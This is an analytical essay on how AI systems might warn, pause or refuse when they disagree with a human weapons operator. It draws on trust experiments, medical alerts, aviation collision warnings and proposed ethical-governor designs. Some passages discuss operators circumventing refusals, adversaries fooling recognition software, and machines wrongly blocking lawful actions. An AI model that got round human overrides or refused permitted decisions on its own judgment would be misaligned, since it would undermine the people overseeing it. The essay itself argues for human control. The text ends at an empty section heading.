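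Leaving operators to discover an aid's reliability for themselves doesn't work well. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 US Army drone operators an hour-long simulated mission with an aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate. The groups scored about the same on two standard trust questionnaires, though operators with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves.

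The gap between the groups was much wider among the most tired operators, who trusted the accurate aid more and the inaccurate one less. Wilson and colleagues take this to mean that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a system's errors, which contradicts the common worry that tired people accept anything. But the study divided 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue, which left fewer than four in each group on average. It also measured trust, not the quality of decisions. Most of the operators came in the evening after a working day of more than 12 hours, so even the "low fatigue" group was hardly rested.

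Stating the system's confidence in each case may work better than giving a general figure. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence significantly changed how they relied on it, and describes this change as an improvement. Neither written explanations nor asking people to reflect on their own confidence made a significant difference.

### Giving reasons

Experiments mostly find that giving a reason with a warning makes people more likely to accept it, but no better at judging whether it is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People and the AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

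*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found much the same. People rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI's advice in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only its overall verdict, 63.9 per cent with explanations, and 66.9 per cent when they also saw separate advice for each type of input. But the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they distinguished its good advice from its bad. The AI was right about three quarters of the time, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their score. With warnings that are right one time in six, following them more would lower it.

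So a persuasive explanation could make a poor warning system more harmful. Reasons ought to help more if the operator can check them against something other than the system's own argument. An operator told that "the object extends beyond the tailgate and sags" can look again at that part of the picture, and may or may not see a pipe. "Vehicle pattern inconsistent with hostile classification" sounds authoritative but gives them nothing to look for. Consistent with this, the radiologists, who had a picture to recheck, yielded far less than the drone students, who had none. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and an experiment in which a machine contradicts soldiers with and without checkable reasons would provide much stronger evidence.

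Holbrook and colleagues suggest measures that Buçinca and colleagues tested on people planning meals, such as making people deliberate before they see the advice or showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that deliberating first would help, because every participant chose an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still reversed when it disagreed. A longer pause might help more. Showing advice only on request is unsuitable for a warning, because an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

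### Feedback and training

The robot in the drone experiments was guessing, but participants could not have found this out because the researchers did not reveal the correct answer after each trial. If they had, participants would have seen that the robot's objections were wrong about seven times in ten, and some would surely have stopped listening to it. Operators in the field get little more feedback than the participants did, so exercises have to provide it.

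The feedback should cover the operator's accuracy as well as the machine's. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that overconfidence is the main cause of under-acceptance, operators need to see how often their own identifications are wrong, preferably grouped by how sure they were. An operator who learns that they are wrong about one distant pickup in ten, even when they feel certain, has a reason to look again when the system disagrees.

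Exercises can also teach operators to trust warnings too much. If 2 per cent of intended engagements are misidentifications, an exercise with 100 engagements would contain only two, so trainers will want to add more. Suppose they make half of the intended engagements misidentifications. If a system detects 90 per cent of mistakes and wrongly warns on 10 per cent of correct decisions, 90 per cent of its warnings in the exercise will be right, and operators will learn to give way nearly every time. In the field, only about one in six of the same system's warnings would be right. Trainers would have to tell operators about this difference and include long stretches in which most warnings are false.

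Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore move operators from ignoring warnings to relying on them too much. This is a reason to test operators after the course with both correct and false warnings, and to score the two separately.

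## Warnings after a human decision in medicine and aviation

Most of the experiments on machine disagreement lasted an hour or two, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Radiologists, prescribers and pilots get comparable warnings at work about decisions that can be fatal.

### The safety net in German breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read scans with software that included a "safety net". After a radiologist judged a scan normal, the software showed an alert if it had rated the scan highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or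 reject the alert.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report of this study (known as PRAIM), gives the following numbers.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the scan normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
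| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 per cent of the alerts, so they changed their minds far more often than the veterinary radiologists described earlier. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38 per cent had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all women recalled in this group.

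Alerts appeared for only 0.9 per cent of women, which may help to explain why radiologists took them seriously. Even if every alert that didn't lead to a diagnosis was false, the false-warning rate was about 0.8 per cent, far below the 10 per cent in the earlier example of a weapon system. At that rate, a warning system for engagements that detected only half of 20 misidentifications among 1,000 intended engagements would give 10 correct warnings and about 8 false ones. That rate would be hard to match, though. The German developers had more than two million images, taken from standard angles.

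The PRAIM researchers write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because for more than half of the women only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other might have caught some of the cancers anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, which is close to that difference. The recall rate didn't rise. Since radiologists chose when to use the software, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were confined to the milk ducts, and some of those might never have caused harm.

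It is still unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Nineteen per cent of the accepted alerts led to a diagnosis. If radiologists had accepted alerts at random, the rejected ones would have included the same share, or about 219 cancers. Any smaller number would mean the radiologists could partly tell correct alerts from false ones, which the students in the drone simulation could barely do. The researchers planned to follow these women for two to three years but don't seem to have published the results.

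A British study from 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, suggests that some of the rejections were mistakes. It used past scans from 50,000 women and replaced one of the two readers with software. Radiologists then settled the 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. They overruled mistaken recalls by the software, but also some correct ones, in women whose cancers were found later.

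The absence of an alert was no guarantee either. The German radiologists found 20 cancers on scans that the software had tagged as normal.

### Bringing in a colleague or a new scan

When software disagrees with a radiologist's decision, some clinics send the scan to a second person instead of straight back to the radiologist. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied this in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each scan. If the radiologist saw no need for a recall but the software's score was above a threshold, a breast-imaging specialist reviewed the scan. A specialist who agreed with the software gave feedback to the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

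Specialists reviewed 8.0 per cent of the 208,891 scans. After the clinics introduced the software, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, and the recall rate rose from 10.6 to 11.1 per cent. Most of the researchers work for the software's maker. The first radiologist also had the software's markings from the start, so the study can't show how much the second review contributed. Even if that review accounted for every additional cancer, the specialists would have found only about one for every 81 scans they reviewed.

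*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* found a similar ratio when software read 15,356 women's scans alongside two radiologists. Cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the additional 861 included 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) also used software as an extra reader in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* and found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. A clinic can do about 80 extra reviews to find one cancer. A control room with a spare observer might accept a similar ratio to save a family, but a platoon under fire couldn't do that many reviews.

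New evidence can help more than another look at the same image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms looked normal but whom software rated as high-risk. Some of them had an MRI scan, which can show tumours that a mammogram misses. Over 27 months, cancer was detected late in 4.8 per 1,000 women with the extra scan and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. Late detection meant that the cancer appeared between screenings, had grown beyond 15 millimetres or had reached the lymph nodes.

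The software in that trial predicted risk and did not flag anything the radiologist had missed. Still, the result supports using a disagreement to decide where to send a better sensor. On the village road, that could mean moving the aircraft until its camera can see into the back of the truck.

### Critiquing systems

A critiquing system comments on a person's solution to a problem instead of offering one first. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) introduced the approach for Canada's defence research agency. One of the few tests with practitioners comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, because an antibody that reacts with the donor's blood can make the patient seriously ill. They test the patient's blood against cells with known markers and rule out antibodies that don't fit the pattern of reactions.

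*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared a group of technologists given a critiquing system with a group given no aid. The group with the system misdiagnosed less often across four cases, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000005). However, the p-value doesn't measure how many errors the critiques prevented, and the comparison doesn't test whether critiquing works better than giving people the software's answer at the start.

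Critiques can also address a single step, such as ruling out an antibody on weak evidence. An equivalent warning to the operator would be "No image shows the back of this truck". The approach is promising for engagements because the software could give that warning correctly even if it were worse than the operator at recognising guns. It would only need a record of the views the operator had seen. But blood banks already have rules for ruling out an antibody, and someone would have to write comparable rules for ruling out that a target is a farm truck.

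### Why clinicians override medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians when an order conflicts with, for example, a patient's allergy, another drug or a dose limit. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of these alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that clinicians in a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations, or 92.2 per cent.

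Many of these overrides are sensible. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63.4 to 100 per cent for allergy alerts, but 0 to 95 per cent for drug combinations. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combinations put patients at risk of seizures, sharp falls in blood pressure and other harm. So an override rate alone can't show whether the alerts or the clinicians are at fault.

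Medical alerts are often needless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system gave clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 per cent fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily. Some alerts are needless because of their timing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appeared whenever a doctor started the process before the pharmacist had finished. A weapon system could produce similar false warnings if, for instance, it checked an order before the relevant position report had arrived.

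*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can then get into the habit of overriding alerts, including correct ones. Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for overriding serious ones, and training software to suppress alerts that a clinician tends to dismiss. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, researchers have shown only that these remedies are feasible at single sites. If a weapon's software suppressed the warnings that people tend to dismiss, operators like the soldiers in Kunar might not receive them.

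The reasons clinicians give for overriding warnings also limit the comparison with weapons. In the primary-care study, the most common was "will monitor as recommended", at 44 per cent, followed by a promise to adjust the dose. A doctor can prescribe a risky combination, watch the patient and stop the drug, but an operator can't take back a shot. Overriding a warning is therefore often reasonable in prescribing but would be much harder to justify in an engagement.

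Clinicians also often override alerts because the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them process these drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 63 per cent of the alerts, many more than is usual for medication alerts. But they accepted only 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the published figures imply 96 per cent for everyone else. Past experience with a drug is evidence about how the same patient will respond to it, but an operator who overrode a warning about a different truck yesterday, and heard of no harm, has no comparable evidence about today's truck.

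### Collision and terrain warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to look for another aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". A terrain warning such as "pull up" sounds when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground.

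In their usual form, neither system moves the controls, but airlines train pilots to follow a resolution advisory or a "pull up" warning immediately and look for the cause afterwards. For those few seconds the warning takes priority over the crew's plan, and a resolution advisory also takes priority over an air traffic controller's order. Obeying a false warning usually does much less harm than ignoring a true one, and the crew may have no way to check a warning at night or in cloud.

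The priority of warnings over controllers' instructions was less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute before the collision from recordings.

Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. As its pilot began to do so, with 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the system said to climb. The captain replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The pilot briefly pulled back, but the controller repeated the order and the Tupolev continued down. The Boeing's crew had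 followed their own advisory, so both aircraft were descending when they collided, and everyone on board both aircraft died.

The controller could not see the instructions TCAS had issued to either crew. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but another aircraft's call overlapped with the message and the controller missed it. The controller was covering two workstations alone with a faulty phone system, and maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown the conflict earlier.

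The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other too. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had already shown the danger. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that a trainee controller's instruction also conflicted with TCAS in that case. The aircraft, carrying 677 people in all, passed within 35 feet of each other after the pilots saw the danger and took evasive action. US rules told pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but according to Albright the international rules didn't address the question. In a passage quoted in an aviation forum thread, *Investigation Report May 2004*,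 the BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure was for crews to follow the advisory without delay and then report it, because checking with the controller could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

The operator on the village road could face a similar conflict to the Tupolev's crew if the warning "Friendly vehicle reported here" appears and the platoon commander, who can't see it, repeats the order to fire. Commanders should therefore see the warning too, and everyone should know beforehand how a warning affects an order. The aviation rule applies best to warnings from friendly position reports, which, like TCAS, rely on vehicles identifying themselves. Automatic obedience to an image classifier is much harder to justify because the classifier may make the same mistake as the operator.

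### Differences from an engagement

| Setting | Base rate of mistakes | Time to respond | Feedback | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | At least 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 women | Usually minutes | Weeks after a recall, often years after a rejected alert | None |
| Antibody identification | Varies with the difficulty of the case | Usually minutes or longer | Further tests, or a reaction in the patient | None |
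| Prescribing | Varies with the type of alert | Usually minutes | Monitoring, though harm can be hard to trace | None |
| Collision and terrain warnings | Very low per flight | Seconds | Flight recordings and investigations | Normally none |
| Engagement | Unknown | Seconds to hours | Often none | Usually present |

Base rates affect people's judgements as well as the precision of warnings. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in an experiment flagged 59 per cent of 758 scans, half of which were from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, other radiologists had flagged only 34 per cent of the same scans. Similarly, operators in an exercise full of farm trucks may become more careful about firing than they would be in the field. The exercise could then underestimate how many misidentifications they would make in the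 field, and also mislead them about how often warnings are right.

Software settings also sometimes need to change when a system moves into real use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where the new scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. If that happens with standardised X-rays, a weapon's warning threshold will probably need checking for each new region, season and sensor.

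The screening results apply only to engagements that leave time for a second look. German radiologists typically took 99 seconds to read a scan with a safety-net alert, and 30 seconds to read one that the software had neither flagged nor tagged as normal. An operator watching a house from a drone may be able to look for another minute. For a crew that has only seconds, aviation is the better model, because its warnings give a short instruction that crews have practised following.

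The radiologists' willingness to accept alerts may also depend on feedback. If they accept an alert and the clinic recalls the woman, further tests can soon show whether she has cancer, so the radiologists learn that some alerts are worth their time. But an operator who holds fire may never find out what was in the truck. It would be unwise to expect operators to accept 48 per cent of warnings without some substitute for that feedback, such as later footage of the vehicles they did not fire on.

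Medicine and aviation have little experience with deliberate deception. Tumours don't disguise themselves as healthy tissue, and airliners transmit their positions so that others can avoid them. Combatants, however, have good reason to make a gun truck look like a farm truck. If they do this often, some warnings will look false in hindsight because of the disguise, and operators may start to override warnings about real farm trucks too. Medical and aviation records can't show how quickly that would happen, and estimates of warning precision from peacetime tests may be too high.

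## Advice, pause or refusal

A disagreement warning can be as mild as an amber outline around the truck, or it can prevent the weapon from firing. Stronger warnings are harder to overlook, but they take more time and do more damage when the operator's decision was right. The table lists six warnings in order of strength, with rough estimates of the delay each causes.

| Strength | What the operator sees | How it ends | Delay |
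|---|---|---|---|
| Passive mark | A coloured outline or symbol on the image | The operator fires or holds as before | None |
| Interrupting message | A message that blocks the controls | The operator presses "continue" or "cancel" | A few seconds |
| Written reason | The same message with an empty box | The operator enters a reason or cancels | Perhaps 10 to 30 seconds |
| Timed hold | The objection and a countdown | The time runs out or the operator cancels | Whatever the designer sets |
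| Referral | A notice that someone else is looking at the image | The second person agrees or objects | The time it takes to reach and brief that person |
| Refusal | The objection and what would lift it | The facts change, or the system's information about them does | Open-ended, and the target may escape |

A passive mark is easy to miss, because nothing makes the operator look at it. It suits objections too weak to justify an interruption, as long as there are few of them.

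A warning that interrupts the operator gets noticed, but if it covers the image, the operator has to dismiss it before checking whether it is right. People who see many false warnings also learn to dismiss them without reading them, as clinicians do with medication alerts.

Asking for a written reason slows a careless override and leaves a record of what the operator believed before anyone knew the result. But operators could get into the habit of typing a stock reason, such as "confirmed hostile". A crew under fire can't type, so requiring a written reason from them has the same effect as refusing to fire. A spoken reason would be quicker.

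The designer of a timed hold has to decide what happens when the countdown ends. If the weapon fires, an operator who is still undecided has authorised the engagement by doing nothing. If it waits for a fresh order, the same operator lets the truck go, which is probably the better default outside an emergency. The hold also has to be long enough for something to change. Ten seconds may let the aircraft move to where its camera can see into the back of the truck, but ten more seconds with the same still image only give the operator time to think. It may be better to hold until a condition is met, such as a view of the truck bed, and to use the timer only as a limit.

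Referral brings in someone who may not share the operator's expectations. It fails if nobody answers or if the second person just trusts the first. A junior observer may also hesitate to contradict a commander who has already ordered the shot.

Refusal removes the operator's choice. If the software is wrong, nobody can correct it in time, and operators who have experienced this once or twice will look for a way around the check, such as switching it off or using a different weapon.

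### When refusal does better than a warning

The earlier formula for when to warn can be extended to refusal. As before, p is the probability that the decision is wrong, H and M are the costs of a wrongful and a missed engagement, and x and y are the shares of right and wrong decisions that operators reverse after a warning. Leaving delay aside, the expected loss with a warning is p(1 − y)H + (1 − p)xM, and with a refusal it is (1 − p)M. Refusal is better if

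p / (1 − p) > (M / H) × (1 − x) / (1 − y).

Suppose a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed one. If operators behave like the students in the drone simulation, who reversed 53 per cent of their right decisions and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, refusal is better once the probability of a mistake exceeds about 1.7 per cent. For more discerning operators, who reverse 10 per cent of their right decisions and 90 per cent of their wrong ones, the threshold is about 8 per cent. In a tank battle where missing an enemy is as bad as a wrongful engagement, the thresholds for the two groups are 63 and 90 per cent.

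The thresholds for the quiet case are surprisingly low. Taken literally, they mean that even the earlier system, whose warnings are right 16 per cent of the time, should refuse outright at a quiet observation post. That is hard to accept, because the system would block more than five lawful engagements for every mistake it caught, and operators would probably stop using it. The formula is more useful for comparing operators. The better they are at telling correct warnings from false ones, the more reliable the warnings must be before refusal is better than leaving the decision to them.

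### The ethical governor and the responsibility advisor

Ronald Arkin's robotics group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked out in detail how a machine might refuse to fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes an armed robot with an "ethical governor" that can block its weapon and a "responsibility advisor" that explains the rules to the people in charge and handles their overrides.

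The governor sits between the robot's decisions and its weapon. It applies prohibitions, which come mostly from the laws of war (such as the ban on attacking hospitals), and obligations, which come from the mission's orders. The weapon can fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The software turns sensor data into statements such as "target is near a cultural landmark" and checks them against these rules.

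Arkin's group built a prototype governor and ran it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. One scenario drew on a 2006 case in which US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, which counts as cultural property, and the governor blocked the attack.

This test gave the rules correct inputs. The design assumes that the robot can tell fighters from civilians and accurately estimate its own certainty. If the software on the village road wrongly classed the pickup as a gun truck with high certainty, the governor would allow the shot, because there was an order to stop gun trucks and no hospital or landmark nearby. The governor is much better suited to detecting an attack too close to a known hospital than to detecting that a farmer has been mistaken for a fighter.

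The responsibility advisor starts before the mission by checking that the user has authority and training. It then presents each obligation in plain language for the user to accept, and shows any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility.

During the mission, the operator could override the governor in either direction, but the design makes stopping much easier than firing.

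| | Operator doesn't override | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor forbids firing** | The weapon can't fire | The weapon can fire, but only after two people have authorised it |
| **Governor permits firing** | The weapon can fire | The weapon can't fire, and one person is enough |

When a shot is forbidden, the system would show the operator each rule that the attack appears to break, with an explanation. To release the shot, the operator would have to check off the rules one by one, and a second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, would have to give a coded authorisation. The system would then report the override to higher authorities and to lawyers inside and outside the US military. The operator could stop a shot just by pressing a control.

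Arkin and colleagues express the table as an "exclusive or", in which an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose a single switch worked this way. If an operator pressed it to stop an attack and the governor then withdrew permission by itself, the override would reverse the governor's refusal and the weapon could fire. The requirement for two people guards against this, but separate controls for stopping an attack and permitting one would be safer.

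The design also treats an override mainly as a decision to set aside the laws of war, which Arkin and colleagues would allow, if at all, only when catastrophe is imminent. They suggest that it may be wiser to leave the override out. But many overrides would be disputes about facts. For example, the software might report a hospital in a building that the operator knows the staff left a year ago. An immediate message to the lawyers would discourage reckless overrides, but probably also some correct ones.

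The group built only the part of the advisor that works before a mission. To test it, one experimenter posed as an untrained user and went through two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Experiments on whether these messages make people follow the laws of war more closely were still under way.

### A weapon that only refuses

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for a much simpler system than Arkin's. They think his has to interpret too much, including whether an attack is proportionate, and that complicated reasoning creates more chances for a fatal error. In their design, people choose the target in the usual way. Software in the weapon then checks for a short list of protected things, such as the Red Cross emblem, known protected sites and signs of surrender. If one of them appears unexpectedly in the area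 the weapon will affect, the weapon abandons the order and follows a preset failsafe, which cannot include picking another target.

A check inside the weapon can also catch changes that come after the operator's last look. Galliott and Scholz hope such software might prevent incidents like the one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. The decision to strike may have been reasonable when someone made it, before the train arrived. But passenger trains carry no protective emblem, so they would have to be added to the list, and each addition makes the software harder to get right.

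The farmer's pickup on the village road carries no emblem either, and its driver has no reason to surrender, so the minimal system would not protect them. This is partly offset by the system being easier to build and test, since recognising a standard symbol is a much narrower task than recognising a civilian. Galliott and Scholz propose that governments publish the code and training images so that others can look for weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the system. Their article describes the concept but does not report any test of it.

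### The Canadian engagement aid

Canada's defence research agency developed a decision aid, the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, after drone crews in its simulator lost track of the situation and failed their missions. In *IMPACTS*, Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) describe how the aid divides an engagement into ten steps and withholds weapon release until the crew has completed them.

The crew fills in a checklist to confirm the identification, asks a higher authority for permission to use force, estimates the likely harm to civilians, and asks the authority again before releasing the weapon. A shared board shows everyone which steps are complete. The authority can send a request back with missing or inadequate items marked. If the proposed attack would break the rules loaded into the system, the aid refuses the launch and suggests an alternative, such as a non-lethal one. The authority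 can then change the plan or stop it.

This is the only one of the three designs that soldiers have tried in a large exercise. The exercise took place in Australia in November 2018, and the aid was part of a control system that combined technology from four countries. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator work through three scenarios and took turns as operators in a simulated scenario. Four of them named the aid among the system's top three strengths. One said "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and the experts also credited it with preventing casualties.

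These are opinions from seven people, and the exercise could not separate the aid's effect from that of the other technology. Hou and colleagues do not report how many wrongful engagements the aid prevented or how many lawful ones it delayed.

The aid is best at catching a missed step. A crew that mistakes pipes for a gun will tick "identified" and carry on, and seeing every step completed may make them more confident. The agency's researchers warned that crews might rely on the checklist for their knowledge of procedure, or hesitate to act on something the system had not flagged. A step that required a view into the back of the truck would test the crew's identification more directly.

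### The machine may stop but never start

Galliott and Scholz's weapon has one-way authority, meaning that it may stop an engagement but never start one. This principle could apply to any of these designs, but Arkin's robot as a whole does not follow it, since the robot can open fire by itself when the governor permits.

US policy already gives autonomous weapons a limited power to stop an engagement. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a system that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or ask the operator before continuing (annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023). But the directive also permits systems that select and engage targets by themselves, so the authority it gives machines is not limited to stopping.

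The argument for one-way authority is that a wrongful engagement then requires a person to make a mistake and the machine to miss it. If the machine can also start engagements, its own mistake is enough. The earlier system, for example, gets 10 per cent of its classifications wrong. If it can only stop engagements, it blocks 98 of 980 correct decisions to engage. If it can also start them, and operators have held fire on 1,000 farm trucks, it attacks 100 of those trucks.

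The stop-only restriction has to cover the system's messages as well as the trigger. The system should probably stay silent when it has no objection, because a display of "no objection" or "cleared" could make an operator more confident in a wrong decision, as the robot's agreement did in the drone experiments. Arkin's advisor goes further than such a display. When an operator stops an attack, it lists the mission obligations they are neglecting, although it does not delay the stop.

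### Soldiers under attack

One-way authority can lead to deaths when soldiers need to fire in self-defense. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot has no need to preserve itself, so its designers can require it to let itself be destroyed rather than endanger civilians. That addresses a threat to an uncrewed aircraft above a village, but a platoon on the road still needs protection. An override that requires two people may also come too late if the second is out of radio contact.

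A designer can use weaker interventions in an emergency. The Canadian aid has different steps for troops in contact with an enemy than for a long watch over one person. This is sensible, but soldiers like those in Kunar may mistakenly believe they are in an emergency, and would then get the shorter procedure when they most need a check. One compromise is to let operators quickly override the image classifier in an emergency, but have the weapon still refuse when there is strong evidence against engaging, such as a fresh position report from a friendly vehicle. If one weapon refuses, the platoon still has its others.

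One-way authority is harder to apply to defence against incoming missiles, because it would rule out the Patriot system's auto-fire mode, which exists because people may be too slow to respond. Keeping such modes requires an exception, which is only as safe as the software is reliable at telling a missile from an aircraft with people on board.

### Refusals that are wrong

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system that strikes less reliably can be more ethical if it fails to strike because its designers built in restraint. A weapon that refuses because it has recognised a hospital is working as its designers intended, but one that refuses because snow has caused a classification error is faulty. A wrong refusal can harm civilians as well as soldiers, for instance if a gun truck that the weapon refused to strike reaches a village and opens fire.

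Operators may not be able to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026), the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of its new autonomous combat aircraft, reports that unexpected behaviour could be correct, and that operators have no guidance yet for judging whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken". Without such guidance, he expects them to fall back on intuition under stress and reject what they don't understand. Search is writing about flying, and he excludes target selection and the use of weapons from what he expects the software to control one day, but an unexplained refusal would present the same problem.

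A refusal should come with the image and a checkable reason, such as "Red Cross emblem on roof". If a later review finds that most refusals of one kind were wrong, commanders can change that check from a refusal to a warning until engineers fix it, which is better than leaving operators to work around it themselves.

### Deception by an opponent

An opponent who knows that a weapon will not fire near certain signs has a reason to misuse them. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal and that a false emblem attracts attention, because the Red Cross can say whether the site is its own. The weapon they describe reacts only to protected things that the attack's planners did not expect. If commanders already know about a false emblem, they can take it into account and the weapon will proceed.

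That last feature leaves a gap if the planners have wrongly concluded that a real hospital's emblem is fake. The weapon will treat the emblem as expected and offer no protection, so the people inside will depend entirely on the judgement that the system was meant to check.

Opponents might also try to fool the recognition software. Galliott and Scholz describe one laboratory result in which altered road signs misled a program every time, and another in which a different kind of program recognised the same signs every time. They conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works from every angle and distance, but that the question needs more research. The results date from 2017 and 2018, so neither is a good guide to current software.

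Letting the system stop engagements but not start them limits the damage that deception can do. Someone who deceives such a system can make it block an attack on a lawful target or fail to notice a protected one, but cannot make it attack anyone. If it fails to notice a protected target, the human decision stands as it would have without the system. With a system that can start engagements, the same kind of deception could cause a weapon to attack civilians or its own side.

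### Operators who rely on the machine to catch their mistakes

A person who expects the machine to stop a bad shot may take less care over the decision to fire. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of its proposal. In their earlier article, Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on more complex systems for difficult decisions may lose the skill to make them, which would leave nobody able to take over when the system fails.

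How much carelessness would cancel out the benefit depends on the share of mistakes that the machine catches. If it stops a share d of them, civilians are still better off as long as operators' mistakes increase by less than a factor of

1 / (1 − d).

A system that stops 90 per cent of mistakes would still help unless operators became so careless that their mistakes rose tenfold, from 20 to 200 per 1,000 intended engagements, which seems unlikely. But if the software shares many of the operator's errors and stops only 40 per cent, a rise from 20 to 33 would cancel the benefit. Operators could easily become that much less careful if they believed the system stopped 90 per cent.

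Commanders can check whether operators become less careful because they rely on the machine to refuse by recording each operator's decision before the machine responds and tracking how often those decisions are wrong. In exercises, they can switch the refusal off without telling the operators and see how many simulated civilians die. If operators make more mistakes after several months with the system than before it arrived, the increase gives a direct estimate of how much of the system's protection has been lost.

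## Real misidentifications and what the two safeguards would have changed

Investigators and reporters have reconstructed several misidentifications in enough detail to ask, in each case, whether an image would have shown the error and whether the system held information that could have triggered a warning. Hindsight makes the clues look plainer than they were to the people on duty.

### Radar tracks over Iraq and the Red Sea

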